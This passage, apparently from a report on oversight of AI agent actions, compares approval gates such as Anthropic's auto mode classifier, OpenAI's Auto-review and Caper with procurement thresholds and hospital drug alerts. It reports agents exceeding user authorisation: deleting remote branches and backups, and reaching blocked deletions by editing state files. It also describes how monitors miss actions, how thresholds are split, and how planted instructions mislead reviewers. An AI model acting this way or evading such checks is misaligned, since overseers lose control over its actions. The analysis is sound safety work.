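Splitting can matter more elsewhere. In at least one other procurement system, it was the main way buyers got below a limit after a reform lowered the limit. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, also found bunching below newly introduced limits, especially in construction and services. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, in *Procurement with Manipulation*, found bunching in Italian public works, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials.

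These studies disagree about whether avoiding the strict process does harm. Carril found that contracts under the stricter rules did worse after signing, on measures such as delays and cost overruns. His model puts the best limit at $345,000, a figure that depends on his estimate that officers who share the government's aims handle over 82% of purchases. Szucs (2017) found that giving buyers in Hungary more discretion raised prices. Castro Mendez, Yarygina and Villalba Ortega report in *Discretionary Procurement Flexibilization Efficiency and Rent Seeking* that looser rules in Chile made purchasing much faster but raised unit prices in larger contracts, while prices in smaller ones stayed stable.

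The usual remedy for splitting is to check totals. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Contract Splitting* advises health service bodies in England to cross-reference orders from their biggest suppliers. If splitting a contract keeps it below the threshold for a stricter process, staff should record the reason and tell the relevant governance group. A gate can check totals automatically by applying the $20 limit to each customer's combined refunds for the month, so that a second $19 refund goes to a reviewer. This doesn't catch someone who uses several accounts or waits until the next month.

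### The case for not sorting

The difficulties with sorting are the best argument for a strict uniform standard. If the organisation checks everything, m is zero because no action can be put in an unchecked tier, and an agent can't avoid review by staying below a limit. If someone connects the agent to a new tool, the reviewer sees its first call, even if nobody has thought about what the tool can do.

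Only the strict version has these advantages. A lenient uniform standard has a threshold to exploit and lets most actions through unseen. Even under the strict version, a reviewer can see a wrong action and still approve it. If she catches 15% of wrong actions, she approves the other 85%, including the ones nobody foresaw. She will also see three $19 refunds as three small requests unless the screen shows the total. AWS goes further and says that uniform oversight either severely slows routine work or lets serious decisions through, but it gives no data and sells the tools it recommends for tiering.

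Supporters of tiers can answer much of the argument by putting every unknown action in the strict tier, similar to the way Yan's gate asks the user in uncertain cases. A new tool would then get the three-minute review instead of the 30-second one.

The delay depends on how many actions are unknown. In the example, adding five unknown actions an hour to the usual ten requests would raise the average time to a decision from 6 minutes to 12, and adding eight would raise it to 30. An organisation with new agents or frequently changing tools could easily have more than eight unknown actions an hour.

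If the gate blocks actions it cannot classify instead of sending them to a reviewer, agents fail at some legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues' gate blocked such actions. One of their agents finished 83% of its legitimate tasks with complete records, but about 77% when some records were missing, because the gate could classify fewer actions. They suggest sending these cases to a reviewer with a note of what is missing, so that legitimate work can still be finished, though this lengthens the reviewer's queue.

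Strict defaults also tend to loosen over time. Wang and colleagues point out that each "always allow" click expands an agent's permissions, and that current products have no systematic way to narrow them again. After a few busy months, the list of allowed actions may consist mostly of those people got tired of approving.

A strict default also works only if the gate flags actions it can't classify. If it classifies a destructive command as routine with high confidence, the default never applies. To find such mistakes, someone has to look in the unchecked tier, and Ghanem recommends auditing a sample of what has run there. Although an audit can't restore deleted data, it lets reviewers correct the rule before the next deletion.

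Random samples would have to be large. If m is 10% in the running example, about one action in 450 in the unchecked tier is irreversible, and the organisation would have to read about 1,350 actions from that tier for a 95% chance of finding one. At 30 seconds each, that takes more than 11 hours. It is much quicker to run a few hundred known irreversible actions through the sorting rule and count how many it classes as routine, although this tests only the actions someone thought to include.

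## Automated checks and reversible execution for AI agents

Software can check an AI agent's action in a few seconds for about a cent or less, so an organisation can use it for most actions and save its human reviewers for the rest. How well this works depends on how many wrong actions the software misses and whether anyone can undo them. Anthropic has published error rates for one such system, the auto mode that became the default for most individual users of Claude Code in August 2026.

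### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes three tiers of actions. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, run without a check, and so do actions the user has specifically allowed. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer, goes to a classifier.

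Auto mode ignores some of the user's own rules, such as one that allows any command starting with "python". Many people who approve actions by hand have this rule, which in practice lets the agent run any program it can write. If auto mode kept it, the classifier would never receive the commands that can do the most damage.

The classifier is a language model that works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block the action when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, it reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

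The classifier sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results of tool calls because they may contain planted instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it. When Anthropic tried showing the classifier the tool calls alone, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

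More than twenty default rules describe what to block, such as irreversible destruction, weakened security and changes to shared systems. The classifier also has to determine whether the user authorised the action. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. Auto mode should block this, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

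When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running unattended, it shuts down.

### What the March 2026 figures show

Anthropic tested the classifier on ordinary actions by its employees, on real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to send data out of the company.

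| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary actions wrongly stopped (10,000 actions)** | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| **Real overreach missed (52 actions)** | 6.6% | 17% |
| **Artificial data leaks missed (1,000 actions)** | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages decide to block it. The second stage reviews only the actions that the first one flagged, so adding it can only reduce false stops and increase missed errors. Here it removed about 95% of the false stops and let through about five more of the 52 dangerous actions.

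Anthropic accepted this so that agents would be interrupted less often. With an 8.5% rate of false stops, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions, and the user would have to approve actions by hand again. At 0.4%, the agent would reach the limit after about 5,000 actions. The slow reasoning also runs only on the few actions that the first stage flags.

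An organisation could make this trade differently for different actions. For example, it could send an irreversible action to a person whenever the first stage flagged it, and use both stages for everything else. In the running example, with two irreversible actions an hour, an 8.5% false alarm rate would produce one false alarm about every six hours. The real rate would probably be higher, because irreversible actions tend to look more suspicious than other actions, but a reviewer could handle several times as many false alarms.

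The 17% is a rough estimate based on about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. (6.6% of 52 is not a whole number, so that figure is presumably an average over several runs.) The cases also come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the first stage and choose the classifier's input, so the results probably look better than they would on new cases.

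In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. It might treat "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, or treat the user's earlier approval of something similar as covering the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

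People can also disagree about what counts as consent, so a test needs written rules for it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (November 2026) requires the judge to name the instruction that covers each change the agent made. "Go ahead" covers what the agent had just proposed. Enthusiastic questions, silence and approval of a different piece of work do not cover any change. If the user approved a plan that names three files, the agent may edit all three but may not publish the result.

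### A test on ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on 128 requests in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. The requests covered four maintenance tasks: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the unauthorised ones (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

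Of the 253 actions, 36.8% never reached the classifier because they were edits to project files. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the overall counts. Combined with Ji and colleagues' percentages, they are enough to fill in this table:

| | Unauthorised actions | Authorised actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 27 | 22 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 64 | 47 |
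| **Never reached the classifier** | 51 | 42 |
| **Total** | 142 | 111 |

The gap for file edits mattered in the tasks that involved removing old files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the files that record the system's state. These actions were mis-sorted by type, because editing a project file is normally routine but here had the same effect as a deletion command.

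Overall, 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 36%, were put in the unchecked tier. In the previous section, a tiered standard could tolerate 75% mis-sorting if reviewers were poor at checking everything, but only 17% if they were fairly good at it. The test's 36% lies between the two, although it counts all unauthorised actions, not only irreversible ones.

The classifier judged and allowed 64 of the 115 actions that auto mode missed, so sending it every file edit would still leave most of the misses. It also blocked 31.9% of the authorised actions it judged, so it was poor at telling authorised actions from those it should have blocked.

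The 81% and Anthropic's 17% are compatible, as Ji and colleagues point out, because they come from different workloads. Anthropic's cases are actions that stood out as dangerous in real sessions. Ji and colleagues wrote every request so that the answer depended on what the user had agreed to, the kind of case where Anthropic found its classifier weakest. More than half of the actions in their test were unauthorised, a far higher share than in ordinary work. Another model, Claude Opus, did most of the labelling, with some human verification, so a stricter or looser definition of consent would change the result.

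The share of agents' overreach that auto mode misses depends on an organisation's mix of work. If a fifth of the overreach resembled the test cases and the rest resembled Anthropic's, auto mode would miss about 30% of it. Writing clearer instructions reduces the share of ambiguous cases and may be easier than improving the classifier.

In the running example, suppose an automated check covers all 100 actions an hour and no person reviews anything. Errors cost about $76 an hour if the check misses 17% of wrong actions, and about $364 if it misses 81%. The tiered standard with careful human review cost about $237 an hour, so the automated check would have to catch more than about 47% of wrong actions to do better.

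### Harm in flagged sessions

Catch rates don't measure how much harm occurs in ordinary use. In Anthropic's comparison, described earlier, 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The model that graded the sessions scored severity from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Scores of 7 or more count as "serious", but manual approval did worse at every level Anthropic tested.

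But differences in flagging could account for the whole gap. Suppose manual approval and auto mode each have 100,000 sessions, 63 of them with serious unrequested harm, and the safety systems flag all 63 in both. If the systems also flag 937 harmless manual sessions and 2,562 harmless auto mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm is 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode. That could happen if, for example, blocked actions made a session more likely to be flagged.

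Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many sessions there were in total. The sessions come only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and users had picked their own mode. A better comparison may now be possible, because on 14 August Anthropic began switching users to auto mode if they had never chosen a default. It could compare those users' sessions before and after the switch, counting harm across all sessions rather than only the flagged ones.

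Auto mode has also changed since the spring tests. The classifier now receives the project's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work, and it checks whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the computer. It is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, helped with this by supplying artificial attacks. Across Apollo's tests, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught.

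In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It has been the starting mode in Claude Code on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's settings file can't switch it on, so downloading someone else's code doesn't loosen the user's approval rules.

### OpenAI's automatic reviewer

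OpenAI released a similar system, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run commands without network access. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent, instead of the user, decides whether to allow it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

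The sandbox sorts actions by what they can reach, so nobody has to list every command in advance. An unfamiliar program that tries to contact an outside server fails and needs approval. But actions inside the sandbox get no review, and they can still destroy files in the folder that the agent is allowed to edit. Auto mode's exemption for project files leaves much the same gap.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. It therefore wrongly stopped at most 0.9% of them, since users may have been wrong to approve some of the actions it refused. It missed 9.7% of artificial overreach cases, while auto mode missed 17% of real ones. Artificial cases may be easier to catch, which could explain the difference, and auto mode missed only 5.7% of the artificial leaks in its own test.

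The two companies made opposite choices about what the reviewer gets to read. According to OpenAI's documentation, Auto-review normally receives the results of tool calls and the agent's visible updates, and can look things up itself without changing anything. This gives it facts that Anthropic's classifier lacks, but also exposes it to text that could mislead it. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and warn that it does not guarantee security. Codex stops after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

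Trajectory Labs tested both products in July 2026, in work that Anthropic commissioned. It planted malicious instructions in material the agents would read, in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Against OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. None succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But an average of only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test mainly measured those models' own resistance and provides very little evidence about auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

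### Making an action reversible before judging it

An approval system can also reduce the damage from the errors it misses by making them easier to undo. In the threshold formula, this lowers the loss L, while better checks raise the catch rate d.

With staged changes, the agent works on what look like the real files, but the system stores its edits separately and applies them only when someone commits them. A snapshot records the state of the files at one moment so that anyone can restore it. Delayed deletion hides the data at once but erases it later. Railway, for example, now waits 48 hours before erasing deleted volumes.

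Delayed deletion makes the data inaccessible at once, so any program that still needs it will fail while staff can still restore it. Holding the request for 48 hours doesn't reveal whether anything needs the data, because nothing changes during the wait. The failure may cause harm, so delayed deletion suits an old archive better than a live database. The recovery copy must also be out of the agent's reach, unlike the PocketOS backups, which the agent deleted along with the volume.

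In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, the damage was permanent in 40%, took substantial effort to repair in 29% and was easy to repair in 31%. People are more likely to post about permanent damage than about a file they quickly restored, so the true share of permanent cases is probably lower.

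Overwriting was slightly more common than deletion in these reports, at 44% against 39%. This weakens the argument that version control makes edits inside a project safe. Version control stores only work that someone has saved to it, and some people in the reports lost work they hadn't saved yet.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that stages an agent's changes for the user to review at the end and takes snapshots as the agent works. It also shows the agent which files each command changed, so the agent can undo mistakes. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, but they stayed staged, so the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99%) and interrupted the user less.

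The final review still depends on a person noticing what is wrong. One careful look at the finished work is probably better than 50 quick looks at separate commands, but the reviewer could easily miss a deleted file in a long list of changes.

### Caper: run the command, then decide

Caper, from October 2026, stages each command and has a language model review the command's effects. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a command's text may not show its effects. For example, "make clean" runs whatever instructions the project's build file lists under "clean", which delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another.

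Caper therefore takes a snapshot and runs the command in a sandbox with no network access. It records which files the command changed, which credentials it read and which connections it attempted, and summarizes this in a report, typically under one kilobyte. A language model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result, so the command doesn't have to run again. If the model refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

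In one test, a user asked an agent to migrate a database with a command that would also delete three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because the user had explicitly asked for it. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the model refused. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration step, which left the tables intact.

Wu and colleagues tested approval systems on 682 tasks from SABER, a collection of programming requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out naively. With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no approval system. The six existing systems ranged from 14.8% for auto mode to 21.2% for YoloFS. The rate for YoloFS is high partly because the comparison leaves out its last step, the user's review.

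The comparison with auto mode needs some care, because Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with a Chinese agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and an OpenAI model as the classifier, and Caper's 6.7% came from a different agent program. When they replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier with Caper and kept the same models, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. The confidence intervals (12.2% to 18.0% and 7.8% to 12.7%) overlap slightly.

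A second set of tasks shows why the report helps. Each of 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless counterpart with the same request and command, differing only in the code that the command ran.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
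| The same, plus Caper's report of the actual effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the model had only the conversation, it kept harm fairly low, but only by also blocking most harmless commands. Giving it a prediction of the effects reduced harm further but did not change how often it blocked harmless commands. Giving it the actual effects nearly eliminated these false stops, and harm was lower than with the conversation alone.

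The results are weaker for irreversible losses. In SABER's data destruction tasks, 14.3% ended in harm with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode. Caper's largest gains over auto mode were in code tampering and information leaks. Perhaps the report adds less when the command itself clearly shows that data will be deleted and the hard part is judging whether the user wanted that.

Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, and 6.4 seconds or less in 95% of cases. The language model accounted for nearly all of this time, since running the command in the sandbox added only about half a second when the model approved it. A typical SABER task needed about ten approvals, so the total delay was around half a minute. Each approval cost about 0.13 cents, compared with 50 cents for a 30-second human review in the running example, so the automated check could be worth applying even to routine actions. But agents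 safely finished 48.6% of tasks with Caper, compared with 57.4% with no approval system.

Wu and colleagues designed the second set of tasks themselves and corrected SABER's scoring, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful. Under the original scoring, Caper still did best, with 9.0% against 16.0% for auto mode. The researchers ran each system only once per task, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who knew how Caper worked.

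### What cannot be staged

Rollback restores only what the system controls. It cannot unsend a message, and a payment may be impossible to recover once the recipient has withdrawn the money. The owner of a leaked password can change it, but nobody can undo what someone has already done with it. Secret leaks made up 17% of the harm that Zhong and colleagues found in public reports.

Caper avoids the problem by cutting off network access, so it can't show what an outside service would do. Wu and colleagues suggest passing requests to a stand-in that records them and returns placeholder answers. The approving model could then read the requests, but not the real service's responses.

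The PocketOS deletion was a request of this kind, and only Railway could have made it reversible. Caper would have recorded an attempted connection to Railway, and the approving model would have had the text of the command, but no change in the sandbox would have shown that the command would delete a database and its backups.

Shared systems are also difficult to roll back. If an agent changes a live booking database and customers make 200 reservations in the next hour, restoring the earlier snapshot would erase those reservations too. Staff would have to reverse the agent's changes one by one. They could avoid this by having the agent work on a copy and applying the approved changes to the live database afterwards.

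An agent can often stage the work leading up to an action even when it can't stage the action itself. For example, it can write 40 customer emails as drafts, and each stays reversible until someone sends it. A reviewer can then check all 40 together, which makes a shared error, such as a wrong price, easier to notice.

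## Warnings and hard stops in drug ordering

Hospital staff can cancel a drug order until a nurse gives the first dose, but they can't take back a dose once it has been given. Long before AI agents existed, hospitals were using software to check orders while they could still be cancelled, so there is much more evidence about how people respond to these checks than about how they respond to agents' requests.

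### How the software checks an order

When a doctor or nurse enters a drug order on a computer, the software compares it with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, using a database of known problems. Many of these problems are drug interactions, in which one drug changes the effect of another. If the software finds one of these problems, it shows an alert.

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's hospital group, distinguishes three strengths of alert. A soft stop, or soft warning, shows the clinician the problem but lets them dismiss it and continue with the order. A hard stop blocks the order. A "nearly hard stop" blocks it unless the clinician certifies, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needs both drugs in the flagged combination. Some systems also show information at the side of the screen without interrupting the clinician.

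This is an approval system with many routine actions and a few dangerous ones. Unlike in approval systems for AI agents, the person who answers a soft warning is usually the person who placed the order. A doctor reconsidering her own choice of drug is not an independent check, but she knows the patient much better than the software does.

She also gets a lot of alerts. At Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, 25.6% of 241,915 drug orders over five months set off at least one alert, according to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019). *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a large health system where alerts interrupted inpatient staff 53,106 times a month, taking about 71 hours of their time. Each alert averaged just under five seconds, compared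 with 30 seconds per review in the running example.

### What an override means

Clinicians dismiss, or override, about 90% to 95% of alerts, according to *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*. Most of the alerts are false alarms, so the override rate is not the share of dangerous orders that clinicians miss.

*Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. In the other cases, the doctor was already dealing with the problem or the alert was irrelevant to that patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Prescribers overrode 88.2% of them. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change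 in only 3.2% of those. Many false alarms occurred because the software compared drugs over too long a period or ignored facts about the patient such as heart-rhythm measurements. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner triggered almost half of the alerts.

Even so, if the same 3.2% applied to all of the roughly 33,900 overrides, about 1,100 orders would have needed a change.

Most studies of these systems report an acceptance rate, also called compliance, which is the share of alerts after which the clinician cancels or changes the order. This rate doesn't measure the share of real problems caught. If one alert in eleven deserves action, a doctor who accepted every alert would make ten unnecessary changes for each useful one. At the same ratio, a doctor who accepted 5% of alerts would catch at most 55% of the problems, and only if she accepted no false alarms. A rise in acceptance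 is therefore an improvement only if the extra changes are correct, which has to be checked with other data.

### A tiered hospital and an untiered one

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known comparison of the two designs in this field. It uses a year of alert logs, from February 2004 to February 2005, from two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect interactions. One hospital presented alerts differently according to severity, with hard stops for the most severe, and the other did not. The logs contained 71,350 alerts, 31,876 from the tiered hospital and 39,474 from the untiered one.

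| Severity of the interaction | Accepted at the tiered hospital | Accepted at the untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| **Most severe** | 100% | 34% |
| **Moderately severe** | 29% | 10% |
| **All alerts** | 29% | 10% |

The 100% reflects software that gave doctors no choice, so it doesn't measure their judgement. At the untiered hospital, where the same class of interaction triggered only a soft warning, clinicians went ahead after about two-thirds of the most severe alerts.

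The moderate alerts are more informative because clinicians at both hospitals could override them. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide with nearly the same figures, suggests that the tiered hospital did better because its staff were interrupted less often and so became less habituated to alerts ("alert fatigue").

That may be right, but the comparison can't establish it. Nobody assigned clinicians or patients to a hospital at random, and with only two hospitals, any other difference between them could explain the gap. The doctors may have had different training, the patients may have needed different drugs, or one hospital's screens may have been easier to use. A hospital that builds tiers may also take more care with the rest of its alert system. Paterno and colleagues measured compliance, so the result doesn't show whether fewer patients were harmed at the tiered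 hospital.

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston later made the opposite change when its outpatient clinics replaced the hospital's own strongly tiered software with a commercial system in May 2015. There, every drug interaction alert interrupted the doctor, none was a hard stop, and the tiers differed only in colour, icon and label. Interruptive interaction alerts rose from about 2 per 100 orders to about 11. Acceptance of the most severe alerts fell from 100% to 8.4%, and of the medium ones from 29.3% to 7.5%.

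The new system also used a much larger database of interactions, so some of the fall in acceptance could have come from alerts that doctors were right to override. But acceptance also fell for identical pairs of drugs. Doctors now accepted only 16% to 22% of alerts for three pairs that the old software had blocked particularly often. They also now saw alerts when they signed the finished order, rather than as soon as they picked a drug, and could dismiss several with a single click.

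### Removing the less serious alerts

In March 2016, Brigham and Women's turned off its lowest tier of alerts, which halved the number of interruptive interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose from 9.1% to 12.7%, and of the medium ones from 6.9% to 9.2%. Both rates were still far below the 100% and 29% under the old software. These small gains suggest that alert fatigue was not the main problem, because if it were, removing the least useful alerts should have made clinicians pay much more attention to the rest.

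Johns Hopkins Bayview had made a similar change in January 2014, when it stopped showing interaction alerts of intermediate severity and kept only the severe ones.

| | Five months before | Five months after |
|---|---|---|
| **Drug orders** | 241,915 | 245,757 |
| **Orders with at least one alert** | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| **Acceptance rate** | 5.3% | 7.4% |

The acceptance rate rose by about 40% in relative terms, but clinicians still overrode more than nine in ten alerts. The hospital had also hoped clinicians would pay more attention to other kinds of alert, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed at 7.7% and acceptance of allergy alerts fell slightly.

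The number of orders that clinicians withdrew because of an alert fell from about 3,300 to about 2,900. The hospital did not measure whether the roughly 400 withdrawals that no longer occurred had been needless or whether some had protected patients, so the drop could be an improvement or a loss.

The acceptance rate may have risen without any change in clinicians' behaviour. For orders that set off only one alert, clinicians accepted 398 of 19,217 interaction alerts before the change (2.1%) and 175 of 4,461 afterwards (3.9%). The logs from before the change don't separate severe alerts from intermediate ones. Suppose there were also 4,461 severe alerts before the change, and clinicians accepted 175 of them. The other 223 acceptances would then have come from 14,756 intermediate alerts, a rate of 1.5%. Removing the intermediate alerts would raise the overall rate from 2.1% to 3.9% even if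 clinicians treated severe alerts as before. The study acknowledges this possibility. The Brigham and Women's figures don't have this problem because the comparison is within each tier.

Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015), in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, looked at reported medication errors, a measure closer to harm. An expert panel at one medical centre lowered the severity of 99 of the 201 most frequent interaction alerts. Overrides fell by 6%, and reported errors connected to the important alerts did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring, since a bad choice of alerts to downgrade might have led to more errors. But the follow-up lasted only a month, and staff can only report the errors they notice.

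Cutting the number of alerts therefore seems to help much less than changing what the most serious ones do. Similarly, in Yan's experiment with AI agents, people who got fewer prompts did not become better at refusing the bad ones.

### A nearly hard stop for one dangerous pair

In a randomised trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a block on a dangerous drug combination and had to stop early. Their experience is relevant to hospitals that might want to block every such combination if the strength of the alert matters most.

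The trial concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Together they make bleeding much more likely. Strom told Penn Medicine that this was "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

The trial randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals into two groups. In one group, anyone who ordered the two drugs together saw a message that the software could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could get around this by entering in the order that the antibiotic was there to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by telephoning the pharmacist. In the control group, a pharmacist called the prescriber about the combination, as was usual at the hospitals.

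The trial counted a response as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert.

| | Nearly hard stop | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| **Alerts** | 194 | 148 |
| **Drug not reordered within ten minutes** | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
| **Drug reordered** | 83 | 128 |

By this measure the block worked very well. But four patients in the group with the block were late getting a drug they needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The university's ethics board ended the trial in February 2007, after six months. PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) reports that the hospitals then abandoned the warning.

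According to HealthExec, the board originally thought the block was so obviously beneficial that denying it to the control patients might be unethical. It let the trial go ahead only with monitoring for harm, and that monitoring revealed the delays.

Penn Medicine says none of the four patients was harmed. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health column, says some patients waited up to three days because the prescriber got distracted after the block appeared. If so, the block worked as designed, but nobody followed up on the order it had stopped.

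The definition of a desired response makes this problem hard to see. It counts as a success both a doctor who realised that the combination was dangerous and chose another antibiotic, and a doctor whose patient needed both drugs but who forgot to call the pharmacist. The measure could also understate how well the usual practice worked, because it might not have counted an order that the doctor cancelled after a pharmacist called half an hour later and persuaded them to.

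If the clinicians who faced the block had responded like the control group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have ended without a reorder, instead of 111. The block therefore changed about 85 orders, or 21 for each patient whose treatment was delayed. If one in 20 of the patients with changed orders would otherwise have had a serious bleed, the block would have prevented about four bleeds and delayed four treatments, and whether it was worthwhile would depend on which was worse. The one in 20 is invented, and some of the 85 patients probably needed both drugs. The trial's main outcome was what clinicians ordered, so it can't provide the true figure.

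Some patients urgently need the antibiotic or the drug that prevents clots, so delay can also cause irreversible harm, as it can with the request to lock out an intruder. A strong check on this pair of drugs therefore needs someone who can decide quickly.

The trial is a good argument against blocks that rely on a busy person to remember the next step, but a weaker one against blocks in general. A hospital could have the software alert a pharmacist whenever it stops an order, and have the pharmacist contact the doctor if the order is still unresolved after an hour. The trial did not test that combination. The same precaution would help with AI agents, since a blocked action is easy to lose track of if nobody follows it up.

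### Making clinicians respond

A milder option is to let the order through only after the clinician responds to the alert. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested this in a companion trial that began the same month, reported in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*. The alerts concerned warfarin and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), a group of common painkillers. The control group got the commercial software's passive alert, which needed no response. The other group had to respond, which meant pausing to enter a reason for the override, according to DecenTrialz's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*.

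Among 1,963 clinicians, 114 of 464 alerts that required an answer (25%) were followed by the desired response, compared with 154 of 560 passive alerts (28%). After adjustment, the odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with alerts that required an answer as with passive alerts (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). Requiring an answer may have reduced inappropriate ordering a little or increased it, but a large benefit like that of the nearly hard stop is very unlikely.

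Comparing the two trials is tempting because the same researchers ran them at the same institution at about the same time. In one, clinicians faced a block that was awkward to get around, and their behaviour changed a great deal. In the other, they only had to type something, and it didn't. The drugs and the control groups differed, so the strength of the alert may not explain the whole contrast. Still, organisations often add a "reason" box to an approval screen in the belief that it makes people think. Here it had no detectable effect, and it took up clinicians' time on every alert. (A record of reasons may be useful later, for example in finding bad alerts, but that is a different purpose.)

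### Deciding which orders to block

In *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) review the research on hard stops, which they define as alerts that either prevent an action altogether or allow it only if a third party overrides the block. This includes alerts that require a phone call to a pharmacist to get an order through, but not alerts that require only a typed reason.

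Their review found that hard stops can be useful but called for more research on when to use them. TechTarget quotes its warning that hospitals need to assess possible harms carefully and involve users throughout the design. It also mentions a study in which clinicians readily accepted a hard stop, probably because it rarely appeared. So a hospital that adds hard stops for more and more drugs may lose the acceptance that made the first few work.

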